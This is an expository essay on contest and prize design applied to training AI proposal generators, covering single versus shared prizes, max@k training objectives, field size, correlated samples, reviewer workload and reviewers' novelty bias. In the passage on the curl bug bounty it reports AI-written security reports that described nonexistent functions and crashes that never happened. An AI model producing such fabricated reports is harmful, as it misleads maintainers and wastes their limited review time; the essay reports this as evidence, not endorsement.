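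Economists disagree about how to divide a fixed prize budget, largely because they make different assumptions about luck. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, extended Lazear and Rosen's model to any number of contestants and prizes. Take the case in which the top $r$ contestants share the budget equally, so each gets $1/r$ of it. They then choose their effort $e$ so that

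$$c'(e) = \frac{B_r}{r}$$

where $c'(e)$ is the cost of a little more effort and $B_r$ is how much that effort raises a contestant's chance of finishing in the top $r$. Sharing makes each prize smaller but can also make a prize easier to reach. It increases effort if $B_r$ grows faster than $r$.

With ten contestants and normally distributed luck (standard deviation 1), $B_1$ is 0.154 and $B_5$ is 0.369. A single prize therefore gives an incentive of 0.154, and five equal prizes give 0.074, about half as much. Several prizes can give a stronger incentive than one when luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are fairly common. For example, if luck follows a power law in which doubling a level cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, a single prize gives an incentive of 0.081 and nine equal prizes give 0.190.

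When luck is heavy-tailed, the leader is usually so far ahead that a little more effort from the runner-up would not change the order. Contestants lower in the ranking are closer together, so a prize there gives them a reason to work harder. Drugov and Ryvkin mention sales of creative and innovative products as a typical case of heavy-tailed luck. When luck follows a power law, the best arrangement rewards everyone but the last-placed contestant.

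Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, reach the opposite conclusion by letting contestants choose how much risk to take. Their example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a railway company's contest for the best locomotive. *Cycloped* was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable. *Novelty* was an untried design that could have turned out extraordinarily powerful or failed spectacularly. *Rocket*, a steam locomotive with several recent innovations, won. In the model, a contestant chooses a level of effort and can add any gamble that leaves average output unchanged and never takes output below zero.

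When contestants can gamble, a single prize produces the most effort for a wide range of costs, including when each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. In the corresponding model without gambles, a single prize produces the least effort when costs rise this way. Suppose an effort of $x$ costs $x^2$ and a contestant wants an even chance of producing 0 or 10. Tossing a coin between no effort and an effort of 10 costs 50 on average. An effort of 5 costs only 25, and the contestant can then pick a design that is equally likely to double the result or ruin it. Because moderate effort can now produce a high result, rising costs no longer deter people from competing for a large first prize.

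In many cases the single prize also gives the highest expected best output, which matters most to a sponsor who will use one proposal. Kim and colleagues add that a sponsor who dislikes variation may still want to share the prize.

Ryvkin's two results differ in whether contestants control how much luck is involved. Real proposals involve both kinds of luck, since a team can choose a risky method but can't choose its reviewers. Effort is not a burden to a proposal generator, so neither result about effort carries over directly, which removes the main argument for sharing the reward. The choice of risk does carry over, because training can change how often a generator writes risky proposals.

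A human sponsor often doesn't know how luck will be distributed in a contest. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2026) looked for the prizes that produce the most effort in the worst case, given only an upper limit on the entropy of luck (roughly, how widely it is spread). With a single prize, the incentive depends heavily on how close the race for first place is, and in the worst case it isn't close. Differences between the lower prizes help preserve some incentive in that case.

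With three contestants, the winner should get 91% of the money and the runner-up 9%. With ten, the winner should get 43%, the next three 12% each, and everyone else except the last a smaller amount. If costs are quadratic, as in the $x^2$ example, offering a single prize loses at most 7.2% of effort with three contestants. The worst-case loss rises to 35.5% with four and 98.9% with ten. An ordinary contest would lose much less than these worst cases. Even the cautious split for ten contestants gives the winner three and a half times as much as the runner-up.

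The sponsor's budget also matters. *Crowdsearch* (2023) models contests in which people search for a solution. In this model, a single prize maximises the chance that somebody finds one, but a sponsor with a fixed budget typically does better by dividing it, which reduces participation. If the sponsor can also choose the size of the budget, a single prize is just as good. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models races in which contestants can make a risky move. In these races, a single prize is best only if the budget is small.

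### An experiment with one prize or ten

For *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) ran a contest in Mexico with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific. They asked contestants how digital and cloud technology could give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment. Students and employees of technology firms could enter alone or in teams of up to three, and 132 entrants signed up (93 individuals and 39 teams). The contest lasted 54 hours, from a Friday evening to Sunday midnight.

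After entrants had signed up and formed teams, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups of 66. One group competed for a single prize of $15,000, about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other competed for ten prizes with the same total value: $6,000, $3,000, $1,500, $900 and six of $600. Three of the six judges read each submission without knowing which prizes applied to it. They rated its functionality, ease of use, range of uses, fit with the problem and novelty compared with products on the market. The researchers turned each judge's ratings into ranks, with higher numbers for better submissions, and averaged the ranks.

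| | Ten prizes | One prize | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants who submitted | 30% | 33% | 0.711 |
| Overall rank | 2.43 | 2.78 | 0.227 |
| Novelty rank | 2.61 | 3.21 | 0.042 |
| Novelty rank, teams | 2.72 | 3.38 | 0.095 |
| Novelty rank, individuals | 2.52 | 2.91 | 0.405 |

The single prize produced more novel submissions without a detectable loss of quality. It didn't reduce the number of submissions either, although people in both groups said afterwards that they preferred ten prizes. The proportions of winners fit the theory of Gaba and colleagues well. Half of the 20 entrants who submitted something in the ten-prize group won money, compared with one of 22 in the single-prize group.

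The evidence is thin. There were only 42 submissions, the researchers had planned for about twice as many entrants, and the p-value of 0.042 is just below the usual limit of 0.05. The single prize raised novelty by 0.66 for teams and 0.39 for individuals. The researchers conclude that teams respond much more strongly, but the difference of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.56, so it could easily be chance.

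The risk explanation is also uncertain. Less risk-averse entrants scored about 25% higher on novelty with a single prize than with ten (p = 0.05), while more risk-averse entrants showed no significant difference. Graff Zivin and Lyons had collected the risk data for this analysis but accidentally left the analysis out of their registered plan. If the single prize made people take more risks, their overall ranks should also have varied more. But the standard deviation, calculated from the published standard errors, was about 0.70 with one prize and 0.94 with ten. Perhaps entrants with a single prize looked for unusual ideas without accepting a greater chance of failure, but the sample is too small to tell.

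### Strong and weak contestants

A prize that only the best can win may leave most people with little reason to try. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied this in 755 contests with 2,775 contestants on TopCoder, a competitive programming platform. Each contest gave people 75 minutes to solve three problems, and the top two won cash. TopCoder randomly assigned contestants to virtual rooms of 15 to 20, so the number of rivals each person faced varied by chance.

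In rooms of 19 contestants, compared with rooms of 17, the weakest contestants did about as well, most others did worse, and roughly the top 5% did better. An extra rival lowers everyone's chance of a prize. Contestants in the middle respond by putting in less effort, while the strongest can still expect to win if they work a little harder.

Boudreau and colleagues then fitted a contest model to the data and simulated other prize rules. One rule, which TopCoder did not try, split the contestants into two equal divisions by skill and moved prize money to the upper division until it received seven times as much as the lower. The best score in the upper division rose by about 1,226 points, but the average rose by only 121. In the lower division, the best score fell by 330 and the average by 73. Getting the same gain at the top by raising prizes would have cost over 66% more. In the simulation,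 therefore, concentrating prizes on strong contestants mostly affected the best scores.

The fitted model also implied that contestants benefited from finishing as low as tenth, far below the ranks that won cash. TopCoder publishes skill ratings, and large technology companies look at them when hiring, so a contest with one cash prize can still reward the runners-up. In training, the other proposals get nothing unless the developer adds rewards for them, which makes rewarding only first place harsher than offering a single cash prize in a contest. However, training has no weaker contestants who might be discouraged by a single prize.

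### Training for the best of k

If a sponsor will generate $k$ proposals and use only the best, a developer can train for exactly that. The objective, called max@k, is the expected highest score among $k$ samples:

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1, \dots, r_k)\right]$$

With $k=1$, max@k is the ordinary average. When an answer can only pass or fail, it becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers passes.

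Training can raise the average reward without clearly improving the best proposal. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a generator proposed ideas for improving the training of AI models and was rewarded based on the results of running them. On one task, GRPO raised the average accuracy from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training. On another, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either task. This matters because one breakthrough would have been worth more than many safe ideas. Extra rewards don't necessarily help. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) added one for length, which stopped the model's reasoning from getting shorter but did not raise the total reward.

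Under max@k, a proposal earns credit for how much it raises the best score. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) expresses this credit as the proposal's lead over the best of the other $k-1$ samples, or zero if it is behind. In the earlier example, a safe tenth proposal raises the best score by 0.05 on average and a risky one by 0.36. Training on max@10 therefore favours the risky proposal about seven to one, whereas a fixed prize for first place favours it only two to one.

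The size of the lead also matters when proposals are nearly equal. Suppose three proposals score 9, 8.9 and 2:

| Rule | 9 | 8.9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the scores | +0.72 | +0.69 | −1.41 |
| Fixed prize for the winner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed prize, then GRPO | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Lead over the runner-up | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxPO with $k=2$ | +0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The fixed prize gives the top proposal the full reward even when it leads by only 0.1. If the judge's error on each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, and nothing else is known about the proposals, the one scored 9 is actually better than the one scored 8.9 only about 53% of the time. Yet under the fixed prize, GRPO pushes the 8.9 down as hard as the 2. Basing the reward on the lead keeps it small when the result is close to a coin toss. Had the scores been 9, 4 and 2, the fixed prize would still have been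 1, but the lead would have been 5.

GRPO would undo this benefit by dividing by the standard deviation, which turns leads of 0.1, 0 and 0 back into advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

MaxPO, the method of Takashiro and colleagues, omits the division. A proposal's reward is the average best score of the groups that contain it minus the average best score of the groups that don't. With pairs, every pair containing the 9 has a best score of 9, and the pair without it has 8.9, so the 9 earns +0.1. The pairs containing the 8.9 have best scores of 9 and 8.9, which average 8.95, and the pair without it has 9, so the 8.9 earns −0.05. The 2 also earns −0.05. Among most other sets of proposals, the 8.9 would do much better than the 2, since it would often be the best.

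### Results on mathematics and code

Takashiro and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics problems with $k=2$. They compared MaxPO with PKPO, an earlier max@k method whose credits are never negative. MaxPO increased the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. GRPO was competitive when the models had only a few attempts but fell behind as the number grew.

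In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model that writes programs. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, this raised the chance that a single program passes all tests from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 128 programs does from 54.1% to 51.6%. They then tried several rewards aimed at the best program, scoring each program by the share of tests it passes. They did not train on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

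| Credit during training | CodeContests, one program | CodeContests, best of 128 | MBPP, one program | MBPP, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.070 | 0.619 |
| Best program only, lead over runner-up | 0.394 | 0.678 | 0.090 | 0.546 |
| Best program only, lead over average | 0.375 | 0.702 | 0.086 | 0.609 |
| Max@k over all subsets | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.146 | 0.710 |

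When training gave credit only to the best of eight programs, the best of 128 programs was worse than with no training. Rewarding the best program by its lead over the runner-up is sound in theory, but an estimate from one group at a time is noisy and gives little information about the other seven programs. The successful method considers every subset of $k$ programs in the group, and a program can earn credit in the subsets where it is the best. It also corrects for samples from a slightly older version of the model.

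The improvement is large on MBPP and small on CodeContests, where an ordinary reward with repeated updates reached 0.701. On LiveCodeBench, another test, the ordinary reward reached 0.627 after four passes through the data, compared with 0.616 for the max@k method after one pass. Some of the max@k method's advantage could therefore disappear with longer training.

Ordinary training doesn't always worsen the best of many attempts, either. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised a small model's success rate on mathematics from 19.2% to 42.6% with one attempt and, by a smaller margin, from 62.7% to 69.4% with 32. This result comes from a single training run and stops at 32 attempts, whereas Bagirov and colleagues found the loss at 128.

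Too strict a standard for reward can also harm training. When Bagirov and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, the model's chance of success with one program fell from 21.1% to 9.2%. With partial credit, the model could also learn from programs that nearly worked.

### Choosing how strongly to favour the best

The value of $k$ determines which prompts influence training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the policy that is optimal for pass@k. If a fraction $p$ of its answers to a prompt pass, the pressure towards correct answers is

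$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times the pressure in ordinary training. With $k=10$, this factor is 6.3 for a prompt with a 5% success rate and only 0.02 for one with a 50% success rate. The generator gains little from further practice on the second prompt, because ten attempts almost always include a success already.

Training that focuses on hard prompts can make a model worse on easy ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs an example with an easy prompt (86% success) and a hard one (10%), where changes that help one harm the other. In this example, one step of training on pass@10 raises the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds but lowers the average success rate of a single attempt. A developer whose users see one proposal per question should therefore be wary of training for the best of ten.

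There are also softer ways to favour the best. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on a single problem while it searches for a solution, with what it calls an entropic objective. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes this as

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is close to 0, $J_\beta$ is close to the average score, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximum. For scores of 9, 8.9 and 2, the average is 6.63, while $J_\beta$ is 8.55 at $\beta=1$ and 8.92 at $\beta=10$. Each proposal's weight is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score. At $\beta=1$ the top two get 52% and 47% of the credit, and the third gets almost none. This seems a better fit for a judge who can separate good proposals from bad ones but not the best from the second best.

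The method adjusts $\beta$ for each group so that the weights are as far from equal as if half the samples shared all the weight equally and the other half had none (a divergence of $\ln 2$). For these three scores, $\beta$ would be about 18 and the weights would be 86%, 14% and almost zero, so the automatic setting would magnify the difference of 0.1. A large $\beta$ may also stop the generator from exploring directions that score poorly at first but could turn out well (*CURIO*, 2026).

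In the mathematics and programming experiments, a program could check the answers, which isn't possible for most proposals. When a fallible judge scores them, the highest score in a group is often partly due to error, and max@k gives the most credit to the largest overestimates. Before each update, a developer could have other judges rescore the leading proposals and calculate the lead from the new scores. This would take little extra work if only the top two or three need a second reading, and a proposal that really is far ahead would keep its reward.

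## How many proposals should compete?

A sponsor who will carry out only one proposal can get a better one by choosing from more entries. But each extra contestant makes the others less likely to win, so they may try less hard. Only the first effect applies to a proposal generator, because a model's effort doesn't fall when more proposals compete. A developer can sample as many proposals as the computing budget allows, so the main limit becomes the time judges need to read them.

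### Why two contestants might be enough

Early models favoured very small contests. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argued that a sponsor should not let everyone enter a research tournament, because each contestant puts in less effort when there are more rivals. Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, showed that the sponsor's costs are lowest with two contestants, and Che and Gale (2003) also arrived at two. Two contestants are enough to create competition, and if they are evenly matched, each still has a 50% chance of winning.

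In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) give a different reason for letting only two compete. Their contestants pay for each attempt and decide after each one whether to make another. With $N$ contestants, a prize of $W$ and a cost of $c$ per attempt, each contestant stops at the first result in the top fraction $Nc/W$ of all possible results.

Suppose the prize is £100,000 and each attempt costs £1,000. With two contestants, each keeps trying until they get a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 attempts on average. With ten contestants, each stops once they get a result in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts on average. Both contests average 100 attempts in total, but the winning result is on average 0.67% from the top with two contestants and 0.91% with ten. In the larger contest, more people keep searching after a rival has already found an excellent result.

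This advantage depends on unlimited attempts. If contestants have time for only a few and the quality of results is heavy-tailed, a larger field can be better. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also correct an error in Taylor's paper by showing that, when attempts are cheap but limited in number, an extra rival can make contestants hold out for better results rather than settle for worse ones.

### Effort against luck

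In those models a contestant can buy more attempts. Somebody who submits a single idea can't do that, and may have no way of knowing how much the sponsor will like it. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, call this an ideation project and give the design of a new ring binder as an example. Apart from a constant, the quality of proposal $i$ is

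$$v_i = a \ln e_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $e_i$ is effort, $a$ is how much effort improves the proposal, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck, including the sponsor's taste. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a normal one, and $b$ sets how widely it spreads. If $n$ equally able people compete for a single prize $A$ and a unit of effort costs $c$, each chooses

$$e = \frac{aA}{bc}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

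Effort therefore falls as the field grows, but the best luck among $n$ entrants is on average $b\ln n$ better than a single entrant's. The table compares fields of different sizes with a field of two, for a fixed prize and $a=b=1$.

| Entrants | Effort per entrant | Average quality | Best quality | Best quality if effort stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 64% | −0.45 | +0.47 | +0.92 |
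| 10 | 36% | −1.02 | +0.59 | +1.61 |
| 100 | 4% | −3.23 | +0.68 | +3.91 |

As more entrants compete, the best proposal improves even though the average one gets much worse. Beyond ten entrants, the best proposal barely improves further, because the loss of effort cancels most of the gain from extra luck. When luck matters twice as much as effort ($b=2$), ten entrants improve the best proposal by 2.20 instead of 0.59. The last column is the relevant one for a generator.

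Terwiesch and Xu prove that open entry is always best for ideation projects if the sponsor cares only about the best proposal, but not if the sponsor cares about the average. The first result holds even when $b$ is so small, and luck matters so little, that extra entrants would be harmful, because competing would then cost people more than they could expect to win and they wouldn't enter.

Their result also covers trial-and-error projects, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, where solvers run experiments and submit the best result. Unlike Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contestants, these solvers decide in advance how many experiments to run. Two solvers together spend half the value of the prize on experiments, and ten together spend 90%, so more solvers run more experiments in total.

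### Evidence from 9,661 contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, the competitive programming platform. They studied 645 problems set between 2001 and 2007, each given to several virtual rooms of contestants. Each room counts as a separate contest, for a total of 9,661 contests.

TopCoder tried to put 20 people in a room, but the numbers rarely divided evenly and some people registered without turning up. The researchers compared rooms of different sizes working on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings. (TopCoder settled on random assignment to rooms only in 2004, but average scores fell with extra rivals both before and after that.)

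About half of the problems belonged to a single field and had a fairly standard solution. One asked how many overlapping playing cards it would take to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields, such as a question about basketball strategy that needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Boudreau and colleagues treat the multi-field problems as more uncertain, partly because scores on them varied more.

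| Effect of one extra rival | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems in one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was 283, so five extra rivals lowered it by about 8%. The top score fell by only 0.9 overall, which could easily be chance. Extra entrants made up for the lost effort by adding more chances of an exceptional solution. On single-field problems the top score fell, probably because most people tried the same approach and another entrant added little. On problems that combined fields, another entrant was more likely to try something different.

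The difference between the two kinds of problem is fairly well supported, at 7.7 points with a standard error of 3.1. The evidence that extra entrants raised the top score on combined problems is weaker. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.9 for the gain of 2.2, so the true effect could be zero. The results also come from rooms of 15 to 20 entrants, so we can't infer much from them about contests with two entrants or a thousand.

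The top score may also have held up because the strongest contestants tried harder. In the TopCoder study of 755 contests, Boudreau and colleagues found that these contestants did better when they faced more rivals. Some of the apparent benefit of extra attempts could therefore come from extra effort.

### What extra samples are worth

Without the effect on effort, the value of a larger pool is simple to calculate. If the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 independent proposals is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the pool adds less quality than the one before, but still multiplies the cost by ten.

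Proposals from one generator are often not independent. If they all rely on the same method, they may succeed or fail together. Let $r$ be the correlation between the qualities of any two proposals, and write

$$q_i = \sqrt{r}\,z + \sqrt{1-r}\,x_i$$

Here $z$ is luck shared by all the proposals, $x_i$ is luck specific to proposal $i$, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the best proposal benefits only from differences in $x_i$, because $z$ is the same for every proposal. The best proposal's expected lead over the mean is therefore $\sqrt{1-r}$ times what it would be if the proposals were independent.

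| Proposals | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 |

When the quality of proposals has a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from picking the best one is half what it would be if they were independent. A thousand such proposals are worth about as much as 12 independent ones. Reducing the correlation to 0.5 helps more than sampling ten times as many proposals, because the best of 100 is then expected to be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.62 for the best of 1,000 at a correlation of 0.75.

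A developer could also divide the samples among different approaches. Suppose proposals that share an approach have a correlation of 0.75 and proposals with different approaches have none. A hundred proposals on one approach reach 1.25. Ten proposals on each of ten approaches reach about 2.2, close to the 2.51 of 100 fully independent proposals, with no more proposals to read.

Textual similarity is only a rough guide to $r$. Two research plans may look very different but depend on the same doubtful measurement, so both will fail if it is wrong. Plans that look nearly identical may also differ in one detail that makes only one of them workable.

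The gains from a large pool also depend on the distribution. If quality follows a power law in which doubling a level cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, the best of 10 proposals is on average 2.8 times as good as the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 28 times as good. A sponsor looking for a rare breakthrough therefore has more reason to keep sampling than one looking for a competent plan. (These calculations assume that the judge recognises the best proposal, which becomes harder in a large pool because more bad proposals can receive a high score by mistake.)

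A sponsor can sometimes read proposals one at a time and accept the first that is good enough, instead of fixing the number in advance. If the threshold admits the top 1% of independent proposals, this takes 100 readings on average, and the accepted proposal averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of a fixed 100. The method needs a well-calibrated judge and an upper limit on readings, in case the generator can't meet the threshold.

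### When judges run out of time

In 1418 the office in charge of Florence's cathedral invited designs for its dome. It received more than a dozen and, as Boudreau and colleagues recount, deliberated for more than a year before choosing Filippo Brunelleschi's. Judges with a thousand designs can't be so thorough. Going from 10 independent proposals to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations to the expected quality of the best one, for 90 extra readings. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73 for 900 more, so each extra reading adds about one-thirteenth as much.

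Human reviewers already face this problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found that AI tools had allowed some investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. In July 2025, it limited each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, starting with the 25 September 2025 receipt date (NIH, 2025). Resubmissions and renewals count towards the limit, but training and conference grants are exempt. The agency also no longer considers applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas.

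The cap limits how many applications each person can send, so the total can still rise if more people apply. NIH expected it to affect relatively few investigators, because not many had been submitting more than six a year. It may therefore do little to limit a rise like the one at the European Research Council, where each applicant can have a genuine project that AI makes easier to describe.

The software project curl, whose data-transfer program has billions of installations, tried removing its prize, a bug bounty paid for reports of security flaws. These reports are claims about existing code, not proposals, but they raise the same question of who will read them. In September 2025 the project received three or four a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A security team of seven handled them, and each report took anywhere from hours to several days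 to assess.

Many of the AI-written reports from this period were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, recalled in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that some described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls that move a mistake, and reports went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

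Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that junk reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI models were improving at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The total number of reports later rose again. According to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026, about ten new reports arrived each day over several days that month, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Contest models usually assume that people enter for the prize, but here people kept submitting reports after the bounty ended.

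Better reports also take longer to assess. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to work out whether a technically correct report describes a real danger, a harmless bug or something no user would ever encounter. Stenberg's slides also mention duplicates from people who run the same tools. These duplicates are an extreme case of correlation, since the second report of a flaw takes time to read and adds almost nothing.

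In October the project also cut the number of code changes a contributor can have open at once to two, and from 26 October it began handling reports of low and medium severity in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expects each report to take the same amount of work but hopes that more people will share it. Less than two weeks later, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for sent a single message listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The service rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity.

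### Caps, fees and shortlists

A cap on entries can keep out good proposals as well as bad ones. In *Markets for ideas*, Kireyev (2020) fitted a model to 181 contests with 8,875 participants on a platform where people suggest ideas to large advertisers, then used it to simulate other rules. He reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret to Successful Crowdsourcing Contests* that limiting submissions per person encouraged hesitant people to enter but lowered the quality of the submissions. Most sponsors would have done better with many more prizes, enough for 20% to 30% of the expected entries, and a limit of one prize per person.

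Kireyev's recommendation is for sponsors who want many good ideas, and its benefits depend on attracting people who would otherwise not enter, which is unnecessary with an AI generator. The result about caps is still a useful warning, because a limit on submissions doesn't determine which ones are dropped. If a generator writes 50 drafts and may submit five, the outcome depends on how well the generator, or a screening model that uses little compute, can pick the five.

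Entry fees discourage people from submitting proposals that they don't expect to win. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, which assumes that reading proposals costs nothing, the best fee for ideation projects is zero if the sponsor wants only the best proposal, because every extra entrant helps. Once AI has made applications easy to write, a fee that covers the cost of reading them looks more sensible, although it would be hardest on applicants with little money. NIH's cap avoids this difficulty while still discouraging weak applications, since a researcher who sends one has only five left.

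Some platforms hold a preliminary round instead. In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that competition has risen sharply on Kaggle and on Freelancer, a site for hiring freelancers, since ChatGPT appeared. They model a contest in which the organiser ranks everyone by ability, admits only the strongest and announces the cut-off score. In their model, an organiser who wants to maximise the top performance from a large field does best by admitting two people, which raises the top performance by a third compared with having no shortlist.

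Effort again explains the result. In a large field, the contestants' total effort is worth about as much as the prize, however many are shortlisted. On average, the better of two finalists contributes two thirds of that total, compared with half for the best contestant in an open field. This gain doesn't apply to a generator, because its proposals don't improve when the field gets smaller.

Shortlists can still save a great deal of reading. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 independent proposals, and an AI model gives each a quick score that has a correlation of 0.5 with its true quality. Experts who read a proposal carefully can judge its quality exactly. The expected quality of the chosen proposal, in standard deviations above the mean, is then:

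| Procedure | Careful readings | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| The quick score picks the winner | 0 | 1.6 |
| Experts read 20 proposals chosen at random | 20 | 1.9 |
| The quick score picks 20 and experts read those | 20 | 2.9 |
| Experts read everything | 1,000 | 3.2 |

The two stages together achieve almost nine tenths of the possible gain with 2% of the careful reading. Even a quick score with a correlation of 0.2 raises the result of 20 careful readings from 1.9 to 2.3. A correlation of 0.2 may be closer to current practice, since the best language model in Yusuf's study agreed with individual reviewers about that well. The same score would reach only 0.6 if it were used alone to pick the winner.

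The calculation assumes that the quick score's errors are random. If the screening model consistently marks down unfamiliar methods, experts will never see the proposals that use them, and a larger pool won't help. A sponsor can check for this by giving experts a few rejected proposals, chosen at random and mixed in with the shortlist.

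## How should novelty be weighed against feasibility?

Novelty is how far a proposal departs from what already exists, and feasibility is the likelihood that someone can carry it out with the means available. More novel proposals often seem to be less feasible, so a sponsor has to decide how much feasibility to give up for novelty, and a developer has to write that decision into the reward. Expert reviewers, like screening models, may mark down unfamiliar proposals.

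### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 proposals, averaging about six pages, for work on endocrine (hormone-related) disease, and the 12 best won $2,500 each. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reading it.

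To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian tag each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard medical index. They then looked up every pair of terms in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and calculated what share of each proposal's pairs had never appeared together before. They ranked the proposals by this share.

On a fitted line that adjusts for topic, length and the author's record, the most novel proposal scores 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64). This gap is large, about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little extra novelty raised the scores of more conventional ones. The estimate uses 689 of the 2,130 scores because the researchers had the necessary data only for authors at the host university.

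The experiment assigned evaluators to proposals at random, so it gives good evidence about the evaluators. Those whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Novelty was not randomly assigned, so very novel proposals may have scored lower because they were worse. Boudreau and colleagues think it more likely that reviewers misjudge ideas outside what they know. In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the novelty penalty. If so, asking for a separate feasibility score would not remove most of it.

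Reviewers can also make one another more cautious. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 medical research proposals. Each evaluator scored a proposal alone, then saw other reviewers' scores and could revise their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the other scores were higher or lower. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. In the second experiment they also explained their changes, and those who had seen lower scores tended to look for further weaknesses.

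Suppose two reviewers give one proposal 8 and 4 and another 6 and 6, so both average 6. If the reviewers then discuss their scores, the 8 might drop by 2 and the 4 rise by only 1, which would lower the first proposal's average to 5.5, below the second's. This would hurt novel proposals if reviewers disagree about them more than about others, but it isn't clear that they do. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that average the scores fund safer work. But Boudreau and colleagues looked for a wider spread of scores on novel proposals and did not find one.

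### Which AI-written ideas scientists would adopt

In the largest study of such preferences, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI-written ideas based on their own papers. The scientists they contacted had written 121,640 preprints in all, mostly in biology and medicine, with smaller numbers in chemistry and social science. Each of 26 AI systems received a paper's research problem and background, but not its hypotheses, and proposed hypotheses of its own. Scientists then rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

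(Probability and feasibility are different things here. A cheap, simple experiment can test a hypothesis that is almost certainly false.)

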